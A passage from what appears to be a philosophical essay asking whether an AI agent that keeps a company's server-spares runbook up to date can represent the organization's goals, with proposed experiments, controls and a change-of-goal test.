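| Looks for gaps when engineers resolve tickets | Leaves two, because there is no ticket | Adds what the engineers did, such as borrowing a server, and may leave two |
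| Writes a fresh runbook from what is usual in its training text | Writes the usual number | Writes the same number |
| Keeps edits that reduce shortages | Leaves two or adds more | Adds spares, and may go past four |

The last row depends on the metric. If the program instead keeps edits that cut costs while shortages stay below 1%, it should eventually arrive at one spare in the first version. In the second, it could settle on four if it also had a rule for getting shortages back below 1%. If an agent writes its own skills and revises them only after failed tasks, the result would be more like the third row, because an unnecessary spare doesn't make any task fail.

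The test needs a control because some agents rewrite a runbook whenever they open it. The experimenters should also run identical copies with the delivery time left at three weeks. If 15 of 20 copies change the number after delivery slows down, but 14 of 20 change it when the delivery time stays the same, there is little evidence that the agent responded to the reason. The size and direction of the changes also matter, since raising the number from two to four is different from lowering it to one.

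Like the wheel experiments, such tests measure an agent's output, not how the agent produced it. This is usually enough for an organization that wants to know whether its runbooks will keep up with events. However, there is no obvious number of changes an agent must handle correctly to pass. Dennett points out that engineers differ too. Some have brilliant insights into the reasons for a design, while others work by habit and use a good solution only if it happens to occur to them. A useful result would therefore list which reasons the agent responded to and how long it took.

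### Does the AI writer give the organization its goal back?

The best case for counting an AI agent as a goal-representing component is one that keeps maintaining the runbook. Suppose the engineer has gone and no one still at the company can explain the two spares. The company installs an agent that has a description of the service's purpose, daily figures on failures, delivery and use, and permission to rewrite the runbook. When delivery speeds up, the agent removes a spare. When the last customer leaves, it proposes to remove the other. This is all a goal-representing component has to do. The agent serves a purpose that other people gave it, but so did the engineer. It may even do this part of the job better, since few engineers recalculate every number in a runbook each week.

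Someone who answers no can accept all of this and still point out that a person wrote the description, and that it is another artifact. The company's final aim was to have customers who found the service worth paying for, and timely reports were a means to that. If those customers would now rather have an alert when something unusual happens, they may keep opening the reports until a competitor offers one. Meanwhile the agent will improve the runbook for delivering reports by eight. The missing reason has moved up a level, from why the company keeps two spares to why it sends reports. If the people who knew the answer have left, the company has better procedures but still nothing that represents their ultimate purpose. An agent with a local goal or a metric starts even further from that purpose.

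Going up a level does not by itself rule out the yes answer, because people's reasoning stops somewhere too. The engineer probably never asked whether the company should be in the reporting business. But an engineer who heard at lunch that customers wanted alerts might have wondered whether the spare servers were still worth buying. The change-of-goal test can check an agent for the same ability. In the test, the directors record their decision to replace reports with alerts, but nobody edits the agent's instructions. An agent that reads only those instructions will keep two servers ready for the morning reports. If the agent instead finds the directors' decision and asks whether the company still needs the servers, anyone who still defends the no answer has to explain what the engineer had that the agent lacks.
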